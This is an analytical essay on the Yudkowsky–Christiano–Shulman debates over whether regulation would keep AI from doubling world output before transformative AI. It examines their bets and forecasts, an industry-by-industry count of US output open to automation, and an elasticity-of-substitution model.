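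Yudkowsky allowed that AI might have some economic effect before the end. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, he said that his view "permits but does not mandate" strange and powerful uses of AI a couple of years beforehand. It also allows for enormous sales of AI chips, provided that people use them at the edges of the economy and not in the industries that supply everything else. He could imagine much better coding assistants and a $100 billion industry in artificial companions by 2031. An industry of that size would add only about 0.1% to world output.

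Yudkowsky made his largest concession when Christiano suggested a bet that world output would grow by 10% in a single year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky thought that would be hard to reach, and wanted to exclude a rebound from a pandemic, but he said his model did not rule it out. AI without general intelligence might, he said, spread to enough industries to produce 10% growth. If AI were clearly the cause, he would agree that it looked like the beginning of what Christiano had predicted. This still falls short of conceding the doubling test, because output growing at 10% a year takes a little over seven years to double.

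He also accepted that the rules might matter more than the technology's limits. In a world with open borders and no restrictions on the supply of housing or medical care, he found it very plausible that output would double before AGI had much effect, though perhaps not within four years. People in that world would already be building cities for imperfect driverless cars. This is a large concession because it makes his forecast depend on politics. If a few big countries loosened their rules, output could grow much faster with the same AI.

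Yudkowsky described how AI might loosen these rules. Someone with a language model far ahead of any political opposition could use it to flood Twitter with persuasive messages in favour of building homes. In a more elaborate version, which he called science fiction, the messages also convince voters and politicians in a few developed countries to open their borders, and world output doubles in four years. He described the AI in this story as relatively crude, which seems to conflict with his argument that only dangerously capable AI could transform the economy against resistance. He regards manipulating people as the most dangerous thing an AI could be good at, so he might say that the system was not crude after all, but then the story would no longer be an example of weak AI doubling output.

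In the conversation with Christiano and Cotra, Yudkowsky named further evidence that would count against his view. If spending on a single AGI project passed $50 billion, he thought an observer should begin to lean weakly toward Christiano's view. Spending of $10 trillion would be perhaps twenty times as likely on Christiano's view as on his own. He would also concede that the world matched Christiano's view if Tesla were preparing a factory that could copy itself completely, including its mines, chips and solar panels. Christiano expected such factories, but not before the four-year doubling.

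Evidence for Yudkowsky's view is harder to identify before it is too late. Both men expect ordinary growth for a while, so a year of 3% growth is little evidence for either. Christiano said he would move toward Yudkowsky's view if AI looked technically able to do far more than it was doing in the economy, or if the AI industry grew slowly. The first would be expected if the regulatory-barrier objection is right, though Christiano admitted that it would be hard to measure.

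### If output did double

Yudkowsky's last answer was that the test doesn't matter much. He granted Simplicio a scenario in which crude AI and better housing policy doubled economic output over four years before AGI arrived. He replied "so what", because he thought everyone would still die. He said the same about a company that made a great deal of money selling a superhuman translator for six months, since in his view neither the growth nor the profits would make the next system safe.

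Yudkowsky is right that a doubling of output would not save anyone by itself, but Christiano never said it would. Christiano cared about the doubling because it would come with warning and with weaker systems to learn from. To dismiss it, Yudkowsky has to show that people would waste the time, and his main evidence is how governments responded to Covid. His answer also doesn't support the objection about regulation, because if he is right, the world could easily pass Christiano's test for slow takeoff and still end.

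He had another reason to doubt that a boom would help. He thought sensible developers would wait to transform the world until they could also stop others from ending it. If they went ahead earlier and then took much longer than six months to stop others, somebody else would build the AI that killed everyone. On this view, four years of extraordinary growth would mostly give competitors time to catch up.

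## Christiano's reply: growth would begin in factories, chips and AI research

Christiano agreed that companies are slow to adopt new technology and that some governments would stop AI from building things. But he thought Yudkowsky was looking at the wrong industries. In the 2021 chats, he and Cotra argued that growth would start in factories, chip plants and AI research, where AI needs little permission, and that growth there could become enormous before housing or medicine changed much.

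### A lag that shrinks

The reply starts with deployment lag, the time between a technology working and people using it widely enough to change output. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) accepted that people deploy present AI slowly and expected them to deploy very powerful AI quickly. He argued that there will be AI in between that takes an intermediate time to deploy. This is plausible because a weak system needs engineers to build software around it and managers to reorganise the work, while a system as capable as a good employee could do much of that itself. The lag L in the earlier inequality would then shrink as AI improved.

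Yudkowsky's objection applies here too, because a better system doesn't shorten a three-year approval process unless it can somehow influence the officials.

Even without regulators, AI with an intermediate lag may not affect the economy before AI with no lag. A system built in year t comes into wide use in year t + L(t), where L(t) is the lag. Suppose the lag falls steadily from ten years to zero over 20 years. The earliest systems come into wide use in year 10 and the last ones in year 20, so the effects grow over a decade. If the lag instead falls to zero over five years, the last systems are in wide use by year 5, while the earliest would still take until year 10. The most powerful AI then reaches the economy first. Weaker AI has its effect earlier only if the lag shrinks by less than one year per year, so Christiano's argument requires AI to improve slowly as well as smoothly.

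### Where growth would start

Yudkowsky had asked where there was room for an AI revolution when aircraft, medicine and housing were so heavily regulated. In reply, Christiano listed factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines, as well as computers and the hundred other things that go into data centres. He added that the word "factories" covers a thousand different things.

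The items on this list help produce one another. Robots can build factories that make more robots, and solar panels can power the plants that make chips. Christiano said he didn't understand why Yudkowsky kept returning to housing and health care, which are slower and harder to expand and have little effect on other industries. He thought they would not lead growth in either a fast or a slow takeoff. He also wasn't much interested in whether people's welfare would soar during the transition or only afterwards. On his view, world output could therefore double while most people lived in the same houses and saw the same doctors.

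He didn't expect a general industrial boom either. When Yudkowsky pointed out that high valuations for Tesla and Bitcoin had done little to increase steel production, Christiano replied that it probably wouldn't rise in his scenario, and might even fall as manufacturers moved capacity into making computers.

Such a narrow boom has to become very large before it doubles world output. Christiano put the whole computing hardware supply chain, including data centres, raw materials, factories and shipping, at hundreds of billions of dollars a year in 2021. That was less than 1% of world output. An industry that makes up 0.5% of output has to grow 200-fold to double the total by itself, which takes eight years at 94% annual growth.

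Large gains in GDP would have to come from building many more factories, rather than from replacing workers in existing ones. Christiano expected robots to halve the human work in manufacturing, perhaps before anything more dramatic happened, with only a very modest gain in GDP. If manufacturing is a sixth of world output and half of that goes to wages, halving the work frees labour worth about 4% of output, which supports his view.

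### Would every country refuse?

Christiano doubted that every country would refuse to build, and Yudkowsky had answered that rich countries all reject open borders. That example shows that many independent governments can all reject a policy despite its large potential gains.

But the comparison is weaker for goods that can be shipped. Houses have to be built where people want to live, whereas chips and solar panels can be made anywhere. One permissive country could supply other countries even if they banned robot factories themselves. Yudkowsky's example also covers only the developed world, which usually isn't taken to include China, the largest manufacturer.

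One country would still have to grow very fast to double world output in four years. If it produced a fifth of world output and everyone else grew by 3% a year, it would have to grow by about 53% a year and become more than five times as large. It would also need other countries to keep selling it materials and buying its products. So a single exception to the rules is enough to start the growth Christiano describes, but probably not enough to pass his test.

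### Industries that do not face customers

Cotra supported Christiano with examples of AI already in use. Google was using machine learning to allocate work among its TPUs, the AI chips it designs, and programmers were beginning to use Codex, OpenAI's coding model, for routine work. She thought huge gains could come entirely from industries that are mostly unregulated and don't deal with the public, such as manufacturing, shipping logistics, and hardware and software research.

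Yudkowsky objected that sharing work among chips has an obvious limit, because once the chips are busy there is little left to gain. He thought a much better Codex could matter in many more places. Cotra agreed, but said her point was that nobody had stopped Google, and that nobody was likely to stop better tools of the same kind.

Christiano's reply is a good answer to the claim that AI cannot get into the economy, but it doesn't show that AI would transform the economy once inside. Yudkowsky therefore replied that even ten times as many programmers would barely raise world output. In a standard approximation from growth economics, an input's effect on output depends on its share of income. If programmers earn 1% of world income, ten times as many would multiply output by 10^0.01, a gain of about 2.3%.

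Yudkowsky is therefore probably right about the direct effect, but the calculation leaves out what the programmers produce. If they spend their time improving AI, most of the gain comes later, through better AI. Christiano thought it very likely that people would mostly use AI to further improve hardware and software. Shulman examined, industry by industry, how much of the rest of the economy is open to AI.

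### Compute production and total output

Christiano noted that Google already made up about 1% of the US economy, and in his scenario it and its peers would reach 10–20%. He also put all hardware and software research and production at 10–20% of GDP by the time AI took over the work of improving AI. He said visiting "alien accountants" would value those companies at more than 80% of GDP, because they would look ahead to what the companies were about to produce.

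Yudkowsky had never found world output very relevant. He guessed that doubling the world's computing hardware might bring AGI forward by only three months, while Christiano put the effect at about a year.

Yudkowsky then made a partial concession. If AI greatly improved the complete cycle of chip manufacturing, and nothing else held production back, he would regard it as a much more important part of a takeoff than he usually imagined. He gave the example of computing capacity production starting at 2.5% of world output and then quadrupling. He said world output would rise by only 10%, but the change would feel like part of a "foom" story, in which AI rapidly improves itself. The rise would actually be 7.5%, because production would go from 2.5 to 10 units in an economy of 100.

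This would be easy to miss in the output figures. If the quadrupling took four years and everything else grew by 3% a year, world output would grow by about 4.6% a year. That is less than the 5.5% Christiano had quoted earlier in the debate for 2006–07, when AI had nothing to do with growth. If the quadrupling took two years, growth would be about 6.5% a year, which people would notice, but still far below the 19% that the doubling test requires. Total output weights each industry by what people spend on it now, so an industry that matters a great deal to takeoff can have very little effect on the total while it is small.

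This is a problem for Christiano too. If the AI industries grew from almost nothing to 20% of world output in four years while the rest of the economy grew by 3% a year, total output would rise by about 41%. If they reached only 10%, it would rise by about 25%. In both cases, the four-year doubling would be far from complete when AI took over its own improvement. To pass the test, either the rest of the economy would have to grow much faster than usual, or several more years would have to pass before the first one-year doubling began. Christiano did expect AI to become steadily more valuable in many industries, and people and AI working together to outperform AI alone for a while. But his prediction depends on that wider growth, which Yudkowsky thinks regulation will block.

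### What Christiano conceded

Christiano's account depends on AI speeding up AI research gradually. He said that at some point people and AI together would make progress twice as fast as people alone, and that the next doubling in speed might take six months and the one after that three. Yudkowsky asked whether that condition would fail if AI accelerated everything except the journal editors who approve papers. Christiano replied that he meant the overall improvement after allowing for realistic bottlenecks, and that he would have been wrong if a human gatekeeper always held the whole process back.

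This is why he thought a fast takeoff very likely if people kept AI out of AI research and later allowed it. Unused ability would build up in the meantime. Suppose AI could speed up research by a factor that starts at one and doubles every year, and a ban lasts four years. When the ban ends, research becomes 16 times as fast almost at once, without the intermediate stages that would have warned people. But such a ban differs from the rules Yudkowsky mostly had in mind, such as the requirement that a company get a regulator's approval to sell a vaccine. In 2021, a company needed no approval to use a model to help design the next one.

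Christiano made a concession that matters more for the objection when he described the most extreme fast takeoff he found plausible. In this scenario, AI and people are perfect substitutes in research, so AI takes over when its contribution overtakes theirs. AI output doubles once a year until then. The next doubling takes six months and each one after that takes half as long as the one before, so all the later doublings fit into 12 months. If earlier AI has had no physical effect on the economy, the physical growth comes essentially after the software has finished improving, because nobody can build factories fast enough to change output during those 12 months. He called this view "kind of unlikely but at least coherent".

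Regulation could make the second assumption true. If rules and slow adoption kept earlier AI out of the physical economy while laboratories could still use it on software, the world could fail the doubling test without any sudden leap in intelligence. The objection about regulation can therefore hold even if Christiano's model is right. His main defence is that chips, robots and power plants are part of the physical economy, and that AI companies would pay enormous sums for them.

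Christiano expected total spending on building transformative AI, including chip manufacturing and data centres, to be around $10 trillion, and thought a fast takeoff would be significantly more likely if the total were lower. He also said his view would become more like Yudkowsky's if the world went from having spent $100 billion on AI research in all of history to spending $1 trillion in a single year.

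### The bet on 10% growth

Late on the first night of the debate, after the debaters failed to agree on a bet about Codex, Christiano offered to bet that world output would grow by 10% in one year before any catastrophe. He thought this was very likely, though it might happen too late to be a useful warning.

The wording needed work because, as Yudkowsky rightly worried, it could count a rebound from a pandemic as fast growth. If output falls by 3.6% in one year and returns to its old 3% trend in the next, the second year shows growth of 10%. As with the doubling test, the remedy is to measure growth from the previous peak, so that output must end the year 10% above it. World output fell by about 3% in 2020 and grew by about 6% in 2021, so under this rule 2021 would count as growth of only about 3%.

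Yudkowsky was willing to count such growth in Christiano's favour if AI had clearly caused it. Christiano had less to concede because his prediction set no deadline for the growth. Each year of ordinary growth would count slightly against him, but his prediction would fail outright only if the catastrophe came before the growth he expected.

By then Yudkowsky would be dead, along with anyone who might pay him or admit he had been right. Christiano saw this immediately and said they would need a way to give Yudkowsky credit earlier. Yudkowsky replied that in some sad scenarios it would help a tiny bit if Christiano declared him right six months before the end, and Christiano said he cared a lot about those six months.

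Christiano could have solved the money problem by paying Yudkowsky at the start, with Yudkowsky repaying a larger sum if the growth arrived. Yudkowsky had already made a similar bet with the economist Bryan Caplan, who paid him up front and gets back twice as much, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 2030. But Christiano and Yudkowsky mainly wanted evidence about whose way of thinking worked better, and an advance payment doesn't provide any. They agreed to write the bet up properly at some point. About a week later, Christiano said he still disliked that Yudkowsky couldn't win until the end.

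The bet is also a poor test of the doubling prediction. If computing production went from 2.5 to 10 units in one year and the rest of the economy grew by 3%, output would grow by just over 10%. Christiano would win the bet because of an event that Yudkowsky had described as part of a rapid takeoff.

### Looking for an earlier disagreement

It was hard to find a better bet because both men made similar near-term forecasts by extending existing trends. Christiano offered to bet on almost any quantity. Yudkowsky replied that he, too, would usually expect the trend to continue for the next few years, and that his confident predictions were about the very end.

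One possible test of the two views was whether AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, before it raised world growth. Yudkowsky suggested that this would fit his view better than Christiano's. Christiano gave a one in three chance that an automated proof would come before sustained world growth of 7% a year. Yudkowsky put the chance of a proof before the end of the world at about 40% if the end came within five years, and 65% if there was more time.

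The proof came before economic growth sped up. On 20 November 2026, when world output was still growing at about 3% a year, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof while working with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that it is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day.

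This slightly favours Yudkowsky. He thought that AI would probably never drive growth of 7%, so his 40–65% approximates his probability that the proof would come first. That makes the result between 1.2 and 2 times as likely on his view as on Christiano's. Christiano had also said that such a proof would not surprise him much, because 7% growth would come late enough to leave plenty of time for it. The proof is also weak evidence about regulation, because proving a theorem requires no licence and adds almost nothing to output.

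They also disagreed about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would be able to win a gold medal by the end of 2025, while Christiano first gave 4% and later 8%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, so Yudkowsky's forecast was better. But Christiano had already said that a gold medal could come well before any massive economic effect. The result counts against his forecast of how fast AI would improve, but it doesn't show how quickly better AI raises output.

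Lightly regulated industries offer a more relevant test. Christiano argued that if a system able to end the world could appear out of nowhere, then products earning $100 billion a year should sometimes do so too. Yudkowsky could blame regulation for their absence in medicine, but not in software. He said that if he had to bet on a sudden jump in income, he would choose coding assistants or artificial companions because they faced less regulation. Christiano guessed that Codex would quickly reach some level below $10 million a year and then double annually, which would give at most about $320 million after five years. AI companies' revenue has grown far faster than that, but fast growth is different from a sudden jump from nothing. Yudkowsky also noted that revenue is an imperfect measure, because competition can keep a company's earnings well below the value of what it provides.

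Christiano named other signs that he might be living in Yudkowsky's world. One was AI that could run a factory for building automated factories, but that people didn't use or that had only mild economic effects. Another was AI that could fully replace programmers while investment in improving it stayed small. A third was a giant effort by a company like Google to automate itself that had little effect on the outside economy. All of these could appear before a catastrophe, though the first two require people to agree on what AI could do if someone allowed it.

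His simplest test avoids that difficulty. If an industry halves the number of people it needs, its costs should fall by a predictable amount, after allowing for the cost of the new machines. Christiano said he would be a bit surprised if they fell by only half that much, and more surprised if they didn't fall at all. When Yudkowsky asked whether chip plants that became more automated without becoming cheaper or growing much would look more like Yudkowsky's world, Christiano agreed. The test needs only figures on jobs, machinery and costs in one industry, and it could give an answer years before world output moved.

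## Shulman's reply: a count of industries open to automation

Christiano named the industries where he expected growth to start, while Carl Shulman asked how much of the economy AI could enter under existing law. In September 2021 Shulman went through the government's breakdown of US output by industry and told Yudkowsky that he did not buy the "regulation strangles all big GDP boosts" story.

### The 2021 count

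Manufacturing, worth trillions of dollars a year, was the largest item on Shulman's list in *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*. Companies are already allowed to build robotic factories, and he thought the main limit was how many tasks robots could do cheaply enough, which had stopped Tesla from building a more fully robotic factory. Warehouses, which handled logistics worth hundreds of billions of dollars, also faced few regulations, and Amazon's lacked good robot software rather than permits.

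Driving was worth hundreds of billions more. Shulman thought regulators were very enthusiastic about self-driving cars that crashed no more often than people do, but Waymo, Google's sister company, did not yet seem to have reached that standard. Restaurants, grocery shops and hotels came to about a trillion dollars. Using cameras and voice systems to take orders and track stock in those businesses would be worth hundreds of billions, and the law mostly allowed it. Software was close to half a trillion, and hardly anyone regulated how companies wrote it. Finance was over a trillion, with room for AI in sales and management. He also called sales and marketing in general big and fairly unregulated, but gave no figure for them.

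The list comes to somewhat less than $6 trillion, or about a quarter of US output at the time, if "hundreds of billions" means about 300 billion and manufacturing was a little over two trillion. The total is rough because the list mixes industries with kinds of work, so a lorry driver who works for a supermarket belongs under both driving and shops.

In several of these cases, Shulman pointed to a technical or cost obstacle instead of a legal one. Robots that are too clumsy or too expensive hold down output just as a ban would. But better AI can remove a technical obstacle without anyone having to repeal a law. Yudkowsky's argument depends on obstacles that last until AI is dangerous, and a shortage of good robot software is less likely than a ban to last that long.

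### Ways into restricted industries

Shulman treated medicine and law as at least partly open to automation, because a licensed doctor or lawyer can "mechanically administer the advice of the machine" and so serve many more patients or clients without any legal change.

The gain depends on how much of the licensed person's time each case still takes. If AI cuts the doctor's part of a 20-minute consultation to five minutes, one doctor can see at most four times as many patients. If the doctor has to check everything the AI did, there may be no gain. Professional bodies often help write these rules, and they could insist on long checks if they saw AI as a threat to their members' incomes. Treatment also requires nurses, beds and equipment, and faster diagnosis doesn't provide more of them.

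The other way for AI to enter a regulated industry is to do the permitted work more efficiently. Planning law limits what people may build, but builders can still profit from putting up the permitted buildings more cheaply. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026) puts construction's value added, meaning its sales minus what it buys from other industries, at $1.34 trillion a year. If AI halved the labour and equipment needed for the same buildings, it would free resources worth about 2% of US output. This one-time saving would be very profitable for builders but would do little to double the economy.

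Shulman imagined large numbers of extremely persuasive chatbots that could sell, give advice, and coach manual workers through jobs they had no training for. The coaching would bring AI into physical work before robots were good enough to do it. He judged that these chatbots and the rest of his list would be enough to more than double GDP, even with strong cost disease, the tendency of industries with slow productivity growth to take a rising share of spending.

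He gave no calculation for this judgement and didn't say how long the doubling would take. A doubling spread over 15 years needs growth of only 4.7% a year, which would be a remarkable boom but far too slow for Christiano's test. Shulman added two qualifications. AI that capable would be extremely valuable in AI research, so a large share of it would be used there instead of in shops and factories. Before AI could fully automate research, the weaknesses holding it back there would also cause trouble in other industries, to varying degrees.

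### The count with newer figures

The Bureau's table for the third quarter of 2025 lists each industry's value added at a yearly rate, for a total of $31.1 trillion. An industry counts as open to automation if companies may let AI or robots do most of the work without a licence for the worker or approval for the system, and if no law caps how much they produce. It counts as partly open if AI may do much of the work but a licensed person or company must take responsibility for it, or if permits limit how much the industry can produce. It counts as closed if public bodies decide who does the work, or if output comes mainly from something AI can't readily increase.

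| Group | Industries, with value added in trillions of dollars | Total | Share of US output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Manufacturing 2.95; wholesale trade 1.96; retail trade 1.94; information 1.72; hotels and restaurants 0.98; administrative and waste services 0.96; repair, personal and other services 0.66; company head offices 0.58; arts and recreation 0.36; farming, forestry and fishing 0.27 | 12.4 | 40% |
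| Partly open | Professional and technical services 2.52; finance and insurance 2.49; health care and social assistance 2.39; construction 1.34; transport and warehousing 1.03; utilities 0.48; mining 0.38; private education 0.35 | 11.0 | 35% |
| Closed | Real estate and rental 4.26; government 3.47 | 7.7 | 25% |

Shulman's list left out the two closed industries, which are also the two largest in the table. Most real estate output is rent, including the rent that statisticians count homeowners as paying themselves. AI could do the work of estate agents, but real estate output can't grow much unless people get more or better homes. Yudkowsky's point about housing is therefore stronger for real estate, which is 14% of US output, than for construction, which is 4%.

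Government is an odd case because statisticians value most of what it produces at cost. If a tax office used AI to do the same work with half the staff, its measured output would fall. Total output would rise only when the people it no longer needed found other work.

Many of the choices behind the table are debatable. Shulman would probably call finance open, along with most professional services, because these include advertising, research and custom software. Counting both groups as open raises the open share from 40% to 56%. But the table also counts all manufacturing as open, although makers of medicines, aircraft and medical devices need approval for their products.

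A stricter count could start from Cotra's point that the easiest industries to change are those that don't deal with the public. It would include an industry only if it is open to automation, seldom serves customers face to face and mostly sells things that need no prior approval. That excludes shops, hotels, restaurants, recreation and personal services, as well as non-durable manufacturing, which includes medicines, food and chemicals. The remaining industries make up 23% of US output.

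| What counts | Share of US output | How much these industries must grow to double the total | Yearly growth if that takes four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open and partly open industries | 75% | × 2.3 | 24% |
| Open industries only | 40% | × 3.5 | 37% |
| Open under the stricter rule | 23% | × 5.4 | 52% |

*(All other industries stay the same size. Prices stay fixed.)*

These figures assume fixed prices, which makes them too favourable to Shulman. If factories produced five times as much, their goods would become cheaper and count for less in the total. Even at fixed prices, the growth rates in the last column are very high. By comparison, the US information industry, which includes software publishing, grew by 5.4% in 2024.

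The results still count against the claim that regulation closes the economy to AI. Even under the strict rule, the industries left open produce about $7 trillion a year, which is far too much to call marginal. But doubling total output through those industries alone would take an unprecedented industrial expansion, so regulation in the other three quarters of the economy would matter a great deal.

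The open share is also less useful to AI that works only on a computer. Information and company head offices are the only open industries where most work happens at a desk, and they make up 7% of output. Finance and professional services are also desk work and make up another 16%, but workers there often need a licence. Factories, farms, restaurants and warehouses need robots, or many people willing to follow a chatbot's instructions. Capable software could therefore arrive well before AI could do much of the manufacturing work that the law leaves open to it.

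Counting by industry also misses work that is open to automation inside restricted industries. The table counts a hospital's billing office as health care, even though billing doesn't involve diagnosing patients. It also counts a pharmacy counter inside a store as retail, an open industry, even though pharmacy work is restricted. Sorting by task would be better, but the Bureau's table doesn't break industries down that way.

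The figures are a year old, but large industries' shares of output seldom change quickly. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Value Added by Industry* (2026) puts education, health care and social assistance together at 8.7% of output in every quarter from spring 2025 to spring 2026.

A world count would probably put more of the economy in the open group than a US count does. Manufacturing is 9% of US output but about a sixth of the world's, and farming's share is also several times larger worldwide. But wages are much lower in many of the countries where those industries are largest, so replacing workers there saves less money. The US produces about a quarter of world output, so if its economy doubled and no other country's grew, world output would rise by only about 25%.

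### Vaccines, warehouses and translators

Yudkowsky mostly didn't dispute the sizes, but objected that this style of reasoning produces forecasts that sound reasonable and turn out wrong. As an example, he imagined using it in early 2020. He would have predicted that some country was bound to let companies build factories for mRNA vaccines long before the US regulator approved them. Those companies would have sold doses at high prices to individuals, or to a few countries such as Israel. The results would have shown that the vaccines worked, and other rich countries would have stopped copying the American regulator.

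The prediction partly came true. The US government paid companies to start making doses before approval, and China and Russia began vaccinating people before the large trials had finished. But rich countries didn't let people buy unapproved vaccines. The pandemic shows that governments' policies can differ widely without the more permissive governments changing the others' minds.

Shulman replied that pharmaceuticals are among the most regulated tenth of industries, so they are a poor guide to the rest. Even there, many startups were using AI to design drugs, and no regulator had stopped them. He also thought Yudkowsky was using the wrong comparison, because vaccine regulation had moved much faster than normal, though its performance was still "abysmal" by any reasonable standard. Shulman had lost an even-odds bet that the US would control the pandemic, but he had won one that vaccine approval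 and deployment would be faster than ever.

A reader disputed the last claim, noting that a vaccine took about five months in the 1957 influenza pandemic. Another replied that influenza was the exception because makers already had a working vaccine to adapt, and that no other important vaccine had gone from research to distribution in under a year. The Covid record therefore supports Shulman when compared with normal practice, but Yudkowsky when compared with what was technically possible.

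One reader also pointed out that Yudkowsky's vaccine example is about whether somebody will find a way around a barrier, whereas most industries on Shulman's list have low barriers or none. That seems right, and it means the example is persuasive mainly for health care and housing.

A reader raised the more serious objection that regulation might arrive only once computers were close to making an industry much more efficient. People have little reason to ban a technology that doesn't yet threaten them. If the reader is right, a count based on current law overstates how much of the economy will be open to automation once AI is capable of it. American dockworkers, for example, have already won contracts that rule out fully automated ports. Shulman himself listed hostility to AI, driven by social media's role in politics, among the follies he expected.

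Rivalry between countries would push governments to drop such bans, but probably too late to affect the doubling test. If a country with a tenth of its rival's output began doubling that output every year while the rival grew by 3% a year, it would overtake the rival in about three and a half years, and its capacity to make weapons might grow just as fast. Few governments in the rival's position would keep their bans for long. But the pressure is strongest once a country is already growing explosively, and the test depends on what happens before then.

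Yudkowsky also made a more purely economic argument, that Amazon couldn't ship ten times as much just because its warehouse costs had fallen to a tenth. Shulman answered that Amazon's sales had grown faster than its logistics costs had fallen, and that it still had much market share to win. This is a good answer about Amazon but a weak one about GDP, because when a customer switches to Amazon from another shop, total output gains only the resources saved. US transport and warehousing is about 3.3% of output, so cutting its costs by 90% would free resources worth about 3% of output, as a one-time gain.

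An industry's size before automation can also greatly understate the gain from automating it, especially where high costs have kept people from buying. Shulman put the translation industry at tens of billions of dollars a year, and the business of teaching English higher still, but he expected good machine translation to create hundreds of billions in value, partly by making it easier to hire people abroad. Yudkowsky said he had expected working machine translators soon after GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and was still waiting.

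They also disagreed about which uses were worth discussing. Shulman called Yudkowsky's example of artificial companions silly, because it was less than a tenth the size of what large technology companies could do with AI in their own products and operations. Film and video games alone were a much bigger market. Yudkowsky replied that better games don't feed back into the production of other things. That affects how long growth can last, but it makes no immediate difference to the doubling test, since a dollar spent on games counts as much as a dollar spent on steel.

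### A "historically typical haircut"

More broadly, Yudkowsky complained that Shulman had listed cheerful ingredients without saying "how many teaspoons of disaster to add". He asked for a concrete story with as many disasters as usually appear in history books and the news.

Shulman said that the data on past growth already reflected the disasters. That growth came from new technology in a world that constantly mishandled it, so projections from it allow for a normal amount of mishandling. His own examples included the failure to spend as much as possible on larger neural networks during the 2010s. He said AI would be incredibly powerful, and "after a historically typical haircut it's still a lot bigger." Cotra made the same argument about trends in general.

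The argument works if the world wastes a roughly constant share of the growth that technology makes possible. In that case, for output to double in four years, AI would have to make possible a little over six times as much growth as present sources do. If only half the usual share were realized, AI would have to make possible nearly 13 times as much. A bad but not absurd increase in waste could therefore prevent a four-year doubling.

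One reason to expect the share to change is that waiting for approval holds back more output when technology improves faster. Approval takes a fixed number of years, whatever the technology. With growth of 3% a year, a three-year delay keeps output about 8% below its potential. If potential output doubles every year, the same delay keeps output at one eighth of its potential.

A fixed delay postpones growth without slowing it, so this point helps Yudkowsky less than it seems to. Output would still double every year, with each doubling coming three years later. The delay would greatly reduce dollar output at any given date but leave the growth rate unchanged, provided that nothing ended the process during those three years.

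Yudkowsky also distrusted trends in general and compared betting on them to picking up pennies in front of a steamroller, since the losses when a trend breaks exceed all the small wins. Shulman partly agreed. Language models had improved predictably as developers increased their computing power by a factor of 10^8 or 10^9, so he was confident the trend would hold for the next factor of 100 but not for another 10^10. The same caution should apply to the haircut, because the normal rate of folly was observed in a world growing a few percent a year, and nobody has seen how governments and companies behave when growth is six times as fast.

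### Less than a year from human-level AI

Yudkowsky suspected that Shulman's optimism about the economy came from expecting a long wait for dangerous AI. Shulman denied this. He thought broadly human-level AI would lead to an intelligence explosion, or the end of the world, in less than a year. Before then, however, he expected "tons of economic value" from systems with weaker general intelligence but advantages such as vastly more experience than any person. He also expected the economic effect to accelerate, because later systems could manage their own deployment and would depend less on people working beside them.

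This leaves very little time for a four-year doubling after human-level AI arrives. If the explosion counts as the first one-year doubling, that doubling begins almost a year before the explosion, which on Shulman's timeline is when human-level AI arrives or earlier. Weaker systems would then have to produce the whole four-year doubling.

A four-year doubling is a little easier to fit in before the first one-year doubling if factories and power plants hold back physical output after the software has taken off. Suppose the first one-year doubling begins a full year after human-level AI, and output grows by 50% during that year. Output then needs to grow by only a third over the previous three years, or about 10% a year, to complete the four-year doubling. That is still more than three times the present rate, and the growth would have to come from AI that was still below human level.

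Shulman never said this would happen. Yudkowsky asked him which events, if they came before world output had clearly sped up, would convince him that Yudkowsky was right. Shulman first replied that Yudkowsky might be confusing his views with Christiano's. "Tons of economic value" could mean several trillion dollars a year, which would be a huge industry but only a few percent of world output. His count of industries is therefore a better answer to the claim that regulation blocks every large gain than to the narrower claim that output won't double in time.

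When Yudkowsky pressed him again for such evidence, Shulman said he would conclude that he was living in Yudkowsky's world if one discovery made AI's error rate in programming or university mathematics competitions suddenly plunge, with an effect much larger than that of the transformer, the design behind modern language models. This evidence had nothing to do with regulation. Yudkowsky agreed that such a plunge was much more likely on his own view than on Christiano's, though he didn't predict one within the next three years.

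## How far closed industries can hold down total output

The growth rates drawn from Shulman's count assume fixed prices. The effect of falling prices on those rates depends on how willing people are to substitute the goods AI makes abundant for those that stay scarce. The debaters judged this by intuition, but economists have a standard way to calculate it.

### A partly closed economy

Suppose the law keeps AI out of industries that produce a share s of total output, and these closed industries go on producing the same amount, while output in the open industries multiplies by A. The effect on total output depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between open and closed goods. If open goods become 1% cheaper relative to closed goods, purchases of open goods rise by about σ percent relative to purchases of closed goods. The elasticity is very high between two brands of petrol and near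 zero between cars and tyres, because a car needs the same number of tyres however cheap they are.

If total output starts at 1, the usual formula is

Y = [s + (1 − s)A^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

An infinite elasticity gives the fixed-price figures again. With an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes

Y = A^(1 − s),

and with an elasticity of 0.5 it becomes

Y = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/A).

In the last case, total output can't exceed 1/s, however large A gets. Computer engineers know the same formula as Amdahl's law, which gives the most that extra processors can speed up a program when part of it has to run one step at a time.

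If closed industries make up 30% of the economy (s = 0.3), open output has to grow 2.7-fold to double the total when the elasticity is 1, and 3.5-fold when it is 0.5. To do that in four years, the open industries would have to grow by 28% or 37% a year, respectively. If half the economy is closed and the elasticity is 0.5, total output approaches double its starting level but never reaches it, however much open output grows.

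| Closed share | Open growth needed to double the total, elasticity 1 | Open growth needed, elasticity 0.5 | Ceiling on total output, elasticity 0.5 | Ceiling, elasticity 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | × 2.2 (21% a year) | × 2.3 (22% a year) | 10 | 2.7 |
| 25% | × 2.5 (26%) | × 3 (32%) | 4 | 1.8 |
| 30% | × 2.7 (28%) | × 3.5 (37%) | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 40% | × 3.2 (33%) | × 6 (57%) | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 50% | × 4 (41%) | never | 2 | 1.3 |
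| 60% | × 5.7 (54%) | never | 1.7 | 1.2 |

*(Yearly rates are for a doubling in four years. Closed output stays constant.)*

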